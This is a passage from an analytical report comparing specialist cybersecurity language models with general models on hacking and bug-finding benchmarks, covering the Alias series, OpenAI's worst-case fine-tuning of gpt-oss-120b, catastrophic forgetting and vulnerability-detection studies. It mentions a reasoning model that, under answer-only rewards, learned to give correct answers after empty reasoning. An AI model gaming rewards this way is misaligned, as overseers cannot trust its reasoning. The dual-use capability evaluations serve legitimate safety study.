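Each main version of the Alias series scored one or two tasks below the best general model of its time. Between October and January, the Alias series and the best general model each gained 11 tasks. Alias Robotics may have built each version on a newer and stronger base model, or its security training may have improved at the same pace as the best general models. Deciding between these explanations would require each base model's score without the extra training.

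Alias Robotics has not provided that score, and neither the paper nor the company's product pages name a base model. On its *alias0* product page, the company calls the first model "model-of-models intelligence" and describes a system that anonymises a user's request before processing it and restores the details in the answer. This suggests that alias0 combined more than one model, possibly including models from other developers, but does not confirm it. How much of the rise from 6 to 25 came from training is therefore unknown.

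Alias2 did beat several strong general models, including Gemini 3 Pro (21 tasks), GPT-5.2 (16) and Claude Opus 4.6 (24), which came out a month after alias2. However, Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, which suggests that the test does not rank models purely by skill. The cost limit, chance or refusals might explain the drop. Refusals may also explain part of alias2's lead, since Alias Robotics advertises near-zero refusals as a main advantage of alias2 and its researchers published no refusal counts for the general models.

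Alias Robotics tested its own products, and it offers alias2 only to governments and operators of critical infrastructure, which makes outside checks difficult. In its marketing, the company claims that alias2 solves 73% of Cybench at pass@3, the "highest of any LLM", but its researchers reported 76% for alias2 and 82% for Claude Opus 4.5.

The number of attempts also favoured the specialists. In an earlier paper from the company, *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), the models made one attempt at each of 35 Cybench tasks, and alias1 solved 31% against 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the later test, with three attempts at each of 33 tasks, alias1 solved 42% against 48%, which narrowed the gap from 15 points to 6. The two tests aren't identical, but the change would fit if alias1's results vary more from one attempt to the next.

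*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026), another of the company's studies, ran one model, alias2-mini, in five scaffolds on the same 33 tasks, with one attempt per task. The model solved 15 tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code, 15 in OpenAI's Codex, 10 in each of two lighter programs, and 7 in CAI, Alias Robotics' own framework. CAI's lower score may be partly due to its built-in limits of $10 and 100 turns per run, which the other scaffolds did not share. Even so, changing only the scaffold changed the score by up to 8 tasks, as much as the difference between alias0 and alias1. The earlier comparison of the Alias series with general models gives limits on time, turns and money but does not name the scaffold.

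Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then combined four of the scaffolds. Between them, the four solved 17 tasks when run separately and 19 when run in parallel with a shared folder for posting their findings. The researchers take this as evidence that a mixture of scaffolds beats any single one. But they did not measure how many tasks the best scaffold would have solved with four attempts, and alias2-mini had reached 16 with three attempts in the earlier test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra attempts.

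### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI had to consider that it could not take the model back once it was public, and that a skilled attacker could train it further for harmful work. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did such training themselves to see how far it could go. They assumed the attacker was an expert team with its own data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's in-house training methods, they rewarded the model for solving 264 public CTF challenges with a command line and a web browser.

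The final tests used five cyber ranges and a set of professional-level CTF challenges, scored by pass@12, that the team had kept out of the training data. Four of the ranges were fairly simple. The fifth imitated an online retailer and required deeper skill and a longer chain of steps. The comparison models were o3, one of the most capable models OpenAI had released by then, and gpt-oss-120b without the added training.

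On the professional challenges, the trained model scored slightly higher than the untrained one, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored three percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On the ranges, all three models scored zero without help. OpenAI's two accounts differ on whether hints changed this. Wallace and colleagues write that every model scored zero unless it had hints, but OpenAI states in the model card that no model solved any scenario even with them.

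The team also trained gpt-oss-120b to imitate successful sessions by a forerunner of o3, which brought no improvement, and let it propose several next steps and choose among them, which helped a little. No method added more than four points or brought the model up to o3's level. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but someone breaking into a live system would probably set off alarms first.

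Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small gain. In a parallel experiment on biology, most of the improvement came from fewer refusals and from web browsing. On the security tests, the original gpt-oss-120b never refused, so training could not reduce refusals. The trained model did not try browsing in 74% of cases, and it found useful information that way in only 4%.

The model failed mostly for reasons unrelated to security. It misjudged time limits, ran commands that took too long, called tools incorrectly, ignored hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-120b extensively on general tool use, so the authors were not surprised that training on security puzzles added little.

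### Why this is a stronger test of specialization

When an academic team finds that security training adds little, its methods or budget may be the reason. Those explanations are less likely for OpenAI, which used the methods that had produced its own reasoning models. It compared the trained model with the untrained one, kept the professional challenges for the final test, and blocked websites that contained solutions. Refusals hardly affected the scores, since the untrained model never refused on these tests and o3 refused only 0.7% of the time. The comparison model was also reasonably current, although GPT-5 came out within days of the report.

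Unlike developers who sell a specialist model and want it to score well, OpenAI had a reason to prefer a low score, which made it easier to justify releasing gpt-oss-120b. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, was one of the outside reviewers who examined the method. It made 17 recommendations and judged that OpenAI carried out five of the six most urgent and part of the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for classing a model as "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI considers that a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI has not published those criteria. METR reviewed only the method, not the model's abilities as a whole, and a confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. The review provides some reassurance that OpenAI made a serious attempt, but it does not independently confirm the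 result.

OpenAI's result seems to contradict those of Zhuo's team, who gained about ten points with a similar number of puzzles. CTF-Dojo's 486 records came from 274 puzzles, so a shortage of puzzles cannot by itself explain why OpenAI's model gained so little. The training method does not obviously explain it either, because OpenAI also tried training on successful sessions, as Zhuo's team had, and found no benefit.

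The most plausible explanation is the difference between the base models. Zhuo and colleagues chose open models partly because most of them lacked skill at planning over many steps and using tools. Models can learn those skills from solved puzzles, along with the security content. Gpt-oss-120b already had more of these skills from its general training, so it may have had less to learn from a few hundred puzzles. This explanation also fits the improvements Zhuo's team observed, which were largely general.

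The evidence for this is indirect because the tests differ. Most of the puzzles that the Qwen3 models solved were high-school level, and the scores counted one attempt. OpenAI reported professional challenges at pass@12, which can hide an improvement in reliability. For example, training that raises the chance of solving a task in one attempt from 20% to 40% increases the expected pass@12 only from 93% to almost 100%. A direct test would give both base models the same training and score them on the same puzzles with the same number of attempts.

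### What stronger base models leave open

By the summer of 2026, the best open-weight general models, such as GLM-5.2, had far surpassed gpt-oss-120b, so the experiment's result may not hold for newer models. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b only with o3 on the security tests, not with other open-weight models. Every model scored zero on OpenAI's ranges, so the ranges could not have detected a modest gain in intrusion skill from training. Repeating the experiment on a newer open-weight model could detect such a gain.

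The result of such an experiment is hard to predict. If poor time management and abandoned plans held gpt-oss-120b back, a base model without those faults might gain more from the same security training. Zhuo's results give this some support, since the 32B model gained more than the smaller ones. But a stronger general model may already have learned most of what competition puzzles teach, as the comparison between Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120b suggests.

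For a developer deciding whether to release a model, the model's total capability matters more than the gain from specialization. Even if specialization adds only three or four points, an attacker gets a stronger tool by starting from a stronger base model. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach OpenAI's High level if progress continued at a similar pace, and they warned developers against judging each release only by how little it adds to the models already available.

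Their training data also covered cryptography puzzles well but contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, which limits what the experiment shows about specialization. The experiment tested whether training on competition puzzles makes a capable general model better at solving them, but not whether training on real code would make it better at finding real bugs.

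## What security training costs in general reasoning and tool use

Fine-tuning changes parameters that a model also uses for other tasks, so security training can weaken skills outside security. A hacking agent needs some of those skills, and OpenAI's trained gpt-oss-120b failed mostly because it lacked them. A specialist that knows more about attacks but plans less well could be a worse agent than its base model. Tests of specialists on general skills have found effects ranging from a loss of about ten points to a small gain.

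### How the damage happens and how it shows

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a model trains on new material. Fine-tuning optimizes only for fit to the new examples, so if those examples are all about security, nothing prevents updates that make the model worse at algebra. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) explains that the updates can overwrite weights that earlier tasks depended on, which weakens language models' general knowledge and reasoning. Forgetting would lower scores on general exams, even where the question is clear and the answer format is easy.

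Training can also disrupt the format of a model's tool calls. An agent has to write each command in an exact form that the scaffold can read, and if it writes an explanation instead, nothing runs. A model trained for a long time on text without tool calls may drift from that form. The typical sign is that its score on tasks that require tools falls to almost zero while it still answers written questions well.

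The clearest measurement of how specialization affects general tool use comes from mathematics. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) examines Goedel Prover, a model specialized in writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The base model scored 89.4% on BFCL, a general test of calling software functions, and the specialized model scored nearly zero. The researchers then trained the specialized model on 100 records of an agent using tools to write Lean proofs. Its general tool calling improved substantially, even though none of the records involved general tools. A hundred examples are too few to teach such a skill from scratch, so specialization probably suppressed the ability without erasing it.

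The third kind of damage is shorter reasoning. Models pick up the length and style of their training answers as well as the content. Levi and colleagues noticed that the templated answers in their first security dataset gave little justification and short chains of reasoning, which was one reason they rewrote them as longer explanations for CyberPal 2.0. They kept some of the short originals and paired them with requests for a quick reply, so that the model would learn when to be brief. Shorter reasoning would do the most harm on problems with many steps, such as competition mathematics, and little on questions that only require recall.

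Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, can shorten reasoning even more. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this in a version of Cisco's Foundation-Sec that writes out its reasoning before answering. The reward depended only on the final answer, and the model began to give correct answers after empty or meaningless reasoning, in some cases a single word. A test that checked only the answers would not have detected this. Yang's team fixed the problem by penalising reasoning that was missing, very short or repetitive.

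Formatting errors can also make a model seem to lack knowledge. Cisco's researchers tested DeepHat-V1-7B, another small security model, in 2025 and again for the 2026 report. Its score for rating the severity of flaws fell from 0.81 to 0.05 out of 1, and its score on CTI-RCM, the test of classifying flaws, fell from 66.4% to 43.4%. Yang and colleagues explain that DeepHat often did not follow the instruction to put its answer on the last line, where the 2026 grading software looked for it. All the other models followed the instruction.

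### General scores before and after

Cisco has published the most detailed general benchmark scores for a specialized security model. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) compares the chat version of Foundation-Sec-8B with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat version of the same base model. Yang's team later repeated the comparison with different test settings and added the reasoning version of Foundation-Sec-8B. All scores in the table are percentages.

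| General test | Llama, 2025 | Foundation-Sec chat, 2025 | Llama, 2026 | Foundation-Sec chat, 2026 | Foundation-Sec reasoning, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of 57 subjects (MMLU) | 67.9 | 60.2 | 69.8 | 66.0 | 68.3 |
| Mixed reasoning problems (BBH) | 72.5 | 67.7 | 67.4 | 66.7 | 69.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 83.5 | 81.7 | 82.2 | 84.8 | 82.3 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 42.5 | 41.1 | 47.9 | 43.6 | 43.3 |
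| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 86.4 | 84.3 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 79.9 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 79.1 | 81.1 | 86.2 | 86.1 | 83.7 |
| Answers preferred to a reference model's (AlpacaEval 2) | 24.5 | 35.5 | 25.4 | 33.1 | 62.6 |

In 2025 the chat version of Foundation-Sec was 7.7 points behind Llama on general knowledge and 4.8 behind on mixed reasoning. In 2026 the knowledge gap was half as large and the reasoning gap had almost disappeared, but the gap in competition mathematics had grown from 1.4 points to 4.3. The effect of the test settings was about as large as the loss being measured, and only the loss of general knowledge was clear in both years. On AlpacaEval 2, the chat version's answers won more often than Llama's in both years.

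Cisco built Foundation-Sec from the raw Llama base model, which can continue a text but has no training as an assistant, and added its own chat training. Llama Instruct has Meta's chat training instead. The gap between the two models therefore combines the effect of the security text with the difference in chat training, so these figures show what a user gives up by choosing Foundation-Sec over Llama Instruct, but not how much the security text alone reduced general ability. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 probably owes more to Cisco's chat training than to its security training.

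The chat version's results on security knowledge were also mixed. In the 2025 tests, it beat Llama on CTI-RCM, 69.2% to 55.8%, but scored lower on three broad exams of security knowledge, with the largest gap on SecBench, 68.5% to 72.3%. In the 2026 tests, the two models scored within half a point of each other on all three exams.

Yang and colleagues conclude that specialization did not harm their reasoning model's general abilities, and its results on school mathematics and mixed reasoning support this. But in competition mathematics the model stayed 4.6 points behind Llama, even though it wrote out its reasoning and about a third of its main training examples were mathematics and coding problems. Its large lead over Llama on AlpacaEval 2 may come mostly from its written reasoning, which Llama did not produce.

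The same report compares Cisco's reasoning model with GPT-5, which IBM's CyberPal comparison did not include. On CTI-RCM, a task close to the Cisco model's training material, it scored 75.3% and GPT-5 scored 72.8%. Both scored about 70% on a similar test using flaws published in 2024 and 2025. On security questions that require several linked inferences, GPT-5 scored 64.3% and the Cisco model 41.1%.

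Primus, a security model from Trend Micro, allows a direct before-and-after comparison because its developers started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. According to *Primus* (2025), they trained it further on security text, then used instruction training to restore its ability to follow instructions and merged models to balance that ability against security expertise. Weerawardhena and colleagues tested one version from before the instruction training and merging, and one from after.

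| Test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Primus after security text | Primus after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying flaws (CTI-RCM) | 55.8% | 63.9% | 66.6% |
| Knowledge of 57 subjects (MMLU) | 67.9% | 65.0% | 66.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 83.5% | 78.3% | 80.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 42.5% | 32.7% | 37.3% |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 79.1% | 68.6% | 73.8% |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 86.4% | 85.6% | 87.4% |

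Training on security text lowered Primus's scores in competition mathematics and instruction following by about ten points each, but hardly affected its programming. The repair recovered about half of the losses in mathematics and instruction following without reducing the gain in classifying flaws.

Newer specialists have lost much less. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models on security material that a language model had rewritten from a small collection of expert sources. Average security scores rose by 13.1 points for the 8B model and 8.6 for the 32B model. On the 8B model, general knowledge rose from 73.4% to 74.9%, school mathematics rose from 89.7% to 90.0%, and instruction following fell from 90.0% to 88.5%. The 32B model's scores on these three tests changed by at most half a point. The 32B result is better evidence about forgetting because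 the team started from the finished Qwen3-32B, whereas the 8B version started from the raw base model, as Foundation-Sec did.

Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) even report a general gain in *RedSage*. Their 8B specialist, also built from a raw Qwen3 base, beat comparable models by up to 5.59 points on security tests and up to 5.05 on a collection of general tests, though typical gains were smaller. They suggest that their way of training on security can improve general reasoning too. But they also trained the model on general text and a large set of general instructions covering planning, calculation and tool use, which could produce such a gain without the security content.

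None of the general tests in Cisco's two reports measures tool calling, the skill that collapsed in Goedel Prover. *CapTrack* (2026), which proposes broader tests of forgetting, finds that most earlier studies cover only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in practice. Good scores in mathematics and general knowledge are therefore weak evidence that a specialized model can still work as an agent.

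### A software specialist on hacking puzzles

The Cyber-Zero experiments suggest that training a model for a related field may not help it with hacking. Besides Qwen3, Zhuo and colleagues tested SWE-agent-LM, a model fine-tuned to repair software as an agent. Before any security training, its 32B version solved fewer puzzles than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general model, in all three collections, even though software repair also involves reading code, running commands and recovering from errors. The researchers then trained both models on the Cyber-Zero records.

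| Puzzles solved | SWE-agent-LM-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SWE-agent-LM-32B after security training | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct after security training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school (of 91) | 31 | 62 | 65 | 65 |
| University (of 192) | 8 | 9 | 13 | 19 |
| Professional (of 40) | 2 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| All (of 323) | 41 | 75 | 85 | 90 |

Nearly all of the original gap came from the high-school puzzles. On the harder puzzles, the software specialist solved 10 and the general model solved 13, a difference that could easily be chance with one attempt per puzzle. Zhuo's team calls Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct the base model, but also says SWE-agent-LM came from Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, a version for programming. Some of the gap may therefore have existed before anyone trained the model to repair software.

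Zhuo and colleagues conclude that skills in debugging and completing code do not transfer to security. The scores after security training suggest a less drastic explanation, because much of the missing ability seems to have been easy to restore, as with Goedel Prover. The software specialist gained 44 puzzles and the general model 15, which left them almost level. The 7B versions ended with 54 puzzles each, although the software specialist had solved none before the training because it could not follow instructions. The 32B software specialist could still follow basic instructions, so the cause of its low score is less clear.

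The experiment shows that narrow training can make a model worse at a related kind of work, even when both kinds require an agent to use a command line. It does not show that security training has this effect, because SWE-agent-LM had no security training when it fell behind. To test that, researchers would need to give software repair tasks to a security specialist and its base model. Within security, the extra training helped every model, which favours specialization.

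### Failed tool calls and stalled intrusions

A success rate doesn't show whether an agent failed at the task or at calling its tools. In *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, McGrath (2026) recorded every tool call by six open-weight models running on a local server. Each model attacked a deliberately vulnerable web shop with two tools, one for sending web requests and one for encoding text. Each model made 100 attempts at each of eight challenges, for 4,800 runs in all, and success rates ranged from 85.4% to 98.5% across the models. Only seven runs ended in errors such as a malformed tool call or a lost connection. In almost all the other failures, the model used up its allowed turns without finding a request that worked.

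Tool-call failures were more common than those seven runs suggest. McGrath had already dropped three models because they did not call tools reliably. One was gpt-oss-20b, the base model of IBM's largest CyberPal. The fault may have been in the software running the models, but a specialist can still start from a model that already struggles with tools in some settings. McGrath's program also reminded a model to use its tool whenever it replied with text instead, which probably kept some runs from failing.

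The logs also showed models that could describe an attack but not carry it out. Qwen3-Coder correctly described how to reach another customer's shopping basket, then kept requesting its own. Qwen3-32B, the general model behind the largest version of Cyber-Zero, had the lowest success rate and tended to repeat requests that had already failed. Zhuo's team reported that security training made its models better at getting unstuck, so training on hacking records might fix this weakness.

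None of McGrath's six models was a security specialist, so his test can't show whether security training makes tool calls more or less reliable. The Hackphyr experiments give a partial answer. The version trained only to describe the network and write valid actions made fewer invalid moves but never won on the full network, so a model can call its tools correctly and still lack a workable plan.

Failures in long intrusions are harder to diagnose. AISI warns that a stalled run may reflect weak security skill or weak long-term planning, and this applies to its own results. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's tests of single skills. On the 32-step range "The Last Ones", it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was not at the frontier of hacking skill. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on single skills and kept pace with it through the first 11 steps of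 the range, then stalled.

Both open-weight models may have had the necessary skills but been unable to sustain a long plan. But the step where a model stalls may require a skill that the shorter tasks don't cover. AISI also treats its range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. A tester could separate the two causes by restarting the model at the stalled step with a short, accurate summary. If the model then succeeds, it had the skill and probably lost track of the plan. For a specialist, the tester would also need to run this test on the base model, because training could improve single skills while weakening planning, and the two effects could cancel out in the range score.

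### Remedies and their measured effects

The most common remedy is replay, mixing general material into the specialized training data to preserve the model's general skills. Ovadia's team included general instructions in MiST's security training, and Suryanto's team mixed general educational text into RedSage's security text at a ratio of 30%. The results are consistent with replay working, since MiST lost little general ability and RedSage improved. But both teams also gave their models general training at a later stage, so the scores do not show how much replay contributed. Training the same model with and without the general material would measure its effect.

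Replay is easiest when a developer has the original training data, which most companies do not publish. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a workaround used for a model built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. The developers trained it on some of Nemotron's published data and on new examples that Nemotron generated. Generating the examples let them choose which skills to protect, such as chat, instruction following and reasoning.

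Another approach is to make smaller changes to the model. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) cites earlier findings that forgetting is especially common when training adjusts every parameter. LoRA, a popular alternative, freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. But even a few new parameters can change a model's behaviour a great deal. According to *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), LoRA still weakens earlier skills, sometimes about as much as full fine-tuning.

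Merging combines the parameters of two related models, for instance by averaging them, to try to keep the strengths of both. After merging and instruction training, Primus recovered 4.6 of the 9.8 points it had lost in competition mathematics and 5.2 of the 10.5 it had lost in instruction following. The scores do not separate the effects of the two methods.

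## 2025 and 2026: specialist models for finding bugs in code

Small specialist models should have a better chance against large general models at finding flaws in code than at carrying out long intrusions. A model can classify a piece of code as flawed or not in a single answer, with little of the tool use and long planning that security training can damage. Training examples are also easy to get, because every repaired flaw leaves a vulnerable version of the code and a fixed one. Between December 2025 and June 2026, three teams published comparisons of specialist and general models on finding flaws or drafting exploits for known ones. Two concluded that the specialists had beaten the leading general models.

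### VulnLLM-R

*VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model of the same name, fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. As with Hackphyr and Cyber-Zero, general models produced the training examples. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B reasoned in writing about whether code samples were vulnerable, and the team kept only the reasoning that reached the right verdict.

The test set has 7,751 samples, about half of them vulnerable: 142 in Python, 1,800 in C and C++, and 5,809 in Java. For each sample, the model has to decide whether the code is vulnerable and, if so, name the type of weakness. The team scores the answers with F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Precision is the share of flagged samples that are vulnerable, and recall is the share of flaws found. F1 is high only when both are high. On a set that is half vulnerable, a model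 that flagged everything and always named the right type would have 100% recall, 50% precision and an F1 of 0.67.

In one table, Nie and colleagues report that VulnLLM-R scored 0.723 in Python, 0.737 in C and 0.870 in Java. In another, they report 0.730, 0.601 and 0.849. They do not explain the difference, but the lower C score may include the harder samples that span several functions.

The VulnLLM-R team compared their model with its base model, the two models that had written its training examples, and two commercial models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper gives the general models' scores only in charts, but reports that VulnLLM-R beat all of them. The team says this is the first time a small specialist model has outperformed the best commercial models on a security task.

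By December 2025, however, o3 was eight months old and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ten. GPT-5 had been available since August and Claude Opus 4.5 since November. The team also ran Claude as a "non-reasoning model", with answers averaging 283 tokens, although the paper elsewhere lists it among the best reasoning models. There is some doubt about which OpenAI model was tested, because the paper lists o3 but the download page, UCSB-SURFI's *VulnLLM-R-7B*, claims a win over o3-mini, a smaller and older model.

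VulnLLM-R's high Java score may also overstate how well its skill carries over to a new language. Nie and colleagues take the score as evidence of this transfer because the training data had no Java. But all the Java samples come from Juliet, a collection of artificial test programs from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The C and C++ training data also included Juliet programs, so the Java samples may have been familiar in everything except the language.

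The evidence on unfamiliar types of weakness is stronger. The team trained a second version to give only a verdict, without reasoning. It beat VulnLLM-R on the full tests, scoring 0.797 on Python and 0.784 on C. On types of weakness missing from the training data, its Python score dropped to 0.497, while VulnLLM-R's stayed at 0.719. The Python test is small, but the C results showed the same trend, which suggests that the verdict-only version had learned to recognise patterns.

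The base model mattered here too. When the team repeated the training on the newer Qwen3-8B, F1 rose by 0.068 in Python and 0.048 in C and C++, but fell by 0.012 in Java.

### Five real projects

Real bug hunting starts with a whole project, in which almost every function is harmless. Nie's team tested models under these conditions on five programs that DARPA, the US defence research agency, had modified for a contest between automatic bug-finding systems. The programs contain 8,826 functions to check and 25 known flaws. VulnLLM-R, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all ran in the same scaffold, which presents one function at a time with some of the code that leads to it and lets the model request more. The shared scaffold makes this comparison fairer than the first, but VulnLLM-R had an advantage because its later training used records of o3 working in that scaffold.

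The general models raised many false alarms. In FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program with 3,347 functions and two known flaws, Claude flagged 1,834 functions and O3 wrongly flagged 1,057. VulnLLM-R had the lowest false positive rate of the three and found a similar number of flaws overall, falling behind mainly on the web server Nginx.

The scoring rule makes the general models' recall look better than it is. A flaw counts as found if the model flags at least one of the functions that the official repair changed. Claude flagged about 55% of the functions in FreeRDP. A model that flagged that share at random would be credited with finding a flaw with a one-function repair 55% of the time. On Nginx, o3 and Claude also correctly identified some flaws that depended on code they had not received. Nie and colleagues suspect that the two models remembered Nginx from their training. They chose the other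 four projects because those versions were too recent for the models to have seen in training.

With the same scaffold, VulnLLM-R also found 15 previously unknown flaws in current versions of five popular projects. This shows that the tool is useful, but it is not evidence that VulnLLM-R finds flaws better than the general models, because they did not search the same code.

### The SuperIntel study and its 150 samples

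*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) makes the most sweeping published claim for specialists, arguing that general models are unfit for security work and that the field needs its own models. The team is affiliated with SuperIntel and built both of the specialists it tested, so it had an interest in the outcome. Defense-LLM, which judges code, and Attack-LLM, which is for penetration testing, both started from the same open model with 80 billion parameters, which the paper does not name.

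The code test used a balanced selection from the public VulnLLM-R test data. Defense-LLM had an F1 of 0.873 and a false positive rate of 9.7%, compared with 0.833 and 15.3% for OpenAI's Codex 5.3, the best of six general models.

These percentages come from few samples, 78 vulnerable and 72 harmless. The totals follow from the counts and rates in the paper. For example, Defense-LLM correctly flagged 66 samples, which was 84.6% of the vulnerable ones, and raised 7 false alarms, which was 9.7% of the harmless ones. The table lists the counts for all seven models. The range after each false positive rate is a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method), roughly the span of true rates that fit the observed count.

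| Model | Flaws found (of 78) | False alarms (of 72) | False positive rate | Published F1 | F1 on flaws alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-LLM | 66 | 7 | 9.7% (5–19%) | 0.873 | 0.874 |
| Codex 5.3 | 64 | 11 | 15.3% (9–25%) | 0.833 | 0.837 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 20 | 27.8% (19–39%) | 0.811 | 0.833 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 26 | 36.1% (26–48%) | 0.774 | 0.811 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 31 | 43.1% (32–55%) | 0.742 | 0.796 |
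| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 33 | 45.8% (35–57%) | 0.714 | 0.773 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 24 | 33.3% (24–45%) | 0.705 | 0.725 |

Defense-LLM raised seven false alarms on 72 harmless samples, so its true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 19%. Even at 19%, it would raise seven or fewer about one time in forty. Codex's range of 9% to 25% overlaps most of that span. Overall, Defense-LLM judged 131 of the 150 samples correctly and Codex 125. That gap of 4 percentage points is about the size of its standard error, so chance could easily account for it.

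A larger test could have settled the matter. A test needs about 550 harmless samples to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 9.7% and 15.3%. The VulnLLM-R test set that Nie and colleagues describe has more than 3,700 harmless samples.

Against the other five general models, Defense-LLM raised fewer false alarms, and the difference is too large to put down to chance. Dahiya and colleagues give the general models' false positive rates as 10–50% in the abstract but 15–46% in the text, and the range in the text matches the counts.

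The table also shows that the published F1 figures match the average of two F1 scores, one for spotting vulnerable samples and one for spotting harmless ones, instead of the ordinary F1. This average is a legitimate measure, but it penalizes false alarms more. On the ordinary F1, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.833 instead of 0.811, which puts it practically level with Codex, and Defense-LLM still comes first.

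### Caution and skill

A model can lower its false positive rate by getting better at telling good code from bad, or simply by raising fewer alarms. An imaginary model shows the effect of raising fewer alarms. It gives each of the same 150 samples a suspicion score from 0 to 10, and its developer chooses the score at which it raises an alarm.

| Alarm at a score of | Flaws found (of 78) | False alarms (of 72) | Recall | Precision | F1 on flaws alone |
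|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 50 | 3 | 64% | 94% | 0.76 |
| 7 or more | 66 | 7 | 85% | 90% | 0.87 |
| 5 or more | 72 | 21 | 92% | 77% | 0.84 |

The model is equally skilled in every row. With the threshold at 7, it matches Defense-LLM's results. With the threshold at 5, it finds as many flaws as Claude Sonnet 4.6 but raises three times as many false alarms as it does at 7. A single pair of figures for flaws found and false alarms therefore isn't enough to tell whether a model is more skilled or just has a higher threshold.

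Dahiya and colleagues trained Defense-LLM to call code harmless when uncertain. The general models got the same instructions, but their thresholds for reporting a flaw were not adjusted. Defense-LLM raised 13 to 26 fewer false alarms than Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the two Claude models, but missed 4 to 6 more flaws. Some of that difference could come from the choice of threshold. Caution alone does not explain its lead over Codex 5.3 and GPT-5.4, because it found slightly more flaws than Codex and eight more than GPT-5.4. However, GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning switched off.

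A fair test of skill would have every model score how suspicious each piece of code is, set each model's threshold so that all of them raise the same number of false alarms, and compare how many flaws they find.

Even the specialist's false positive rate would be a burden in real projects, where far fewer than half of the functions are vulnerable. In a project with 10,000 functions, 100 of them flawed, Defense-LLM would find about 85 of the flaws and raise about 960 false alarms at its measured rates. Only 8% of its alarms would be real, compared with 90% in the test. Codex would find about 82 of the flaws and raise about 1,500 false alarms. Defense-LLM's false positive rate was measured on 72 samples, so its false alarms could number anywhere from about 500 to 1,900.

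Nie's team found labeling errors in PrimeVul, one of the collections behind its test data. In one case, code labeled as repaired came from an incomplete fix that had introduced a new flaw. A model that flagged such code would be right, but the test would count a false alarm. Because the test has only 72 samples, two or three errors like this would noticeably change the comparison with Codex.

The paper lacks some of the same comparisons as earlier work on specialist models. It gives no score for the 80-billion-parameter base model, so the effect of the security training is unknown. It also omits GPT-5.5, which Lee and Brumley tested for ExploitBench in May 2026. Dahiya's team tried to include Claude Opus 4.8, but the model's safeguards repeatedly blocked the requests.

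Dahiya and colleagues also report more than 100 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, including parts of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many servers. They name some of the projects but not the flaws, and they do not report running a general model on the same code.

### Web applications: the same Claude, better instructions

In the study's other test, the models had no source code and had to find flaws in five working web applications, including an online shop and a bank, which had 118 known flaws in total. According to the abstract, general models found 4–8% of the flaws, or 10–19% with outside security tools, while "domain-specialized agents" found more than 50% in each family of flaws. These results seem to favor specialized models.

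However, every row of the paper's main table reports runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's program for working with its Claude models. The software around the model changed from row to row, but the model was always Anthropic's. The table below adds up the results for all five applications and includes a further run with Gemini.

| Software around the model | Model | Flaws found (of 118) |
|---|---|---|
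| A short instruction and built-in tools | Claude | 17 (14%) |
| The same, plus a controlled browser and a web-testing program | Claude | 36 (31%) |
| Guided agents, one per family of flaws, with those tools | Claude | 83 (70%) |
| The same guided agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48 (41%) |
| A fixed sequence of steps, with program code confirming each flaw | Claude | 68 (58%) |

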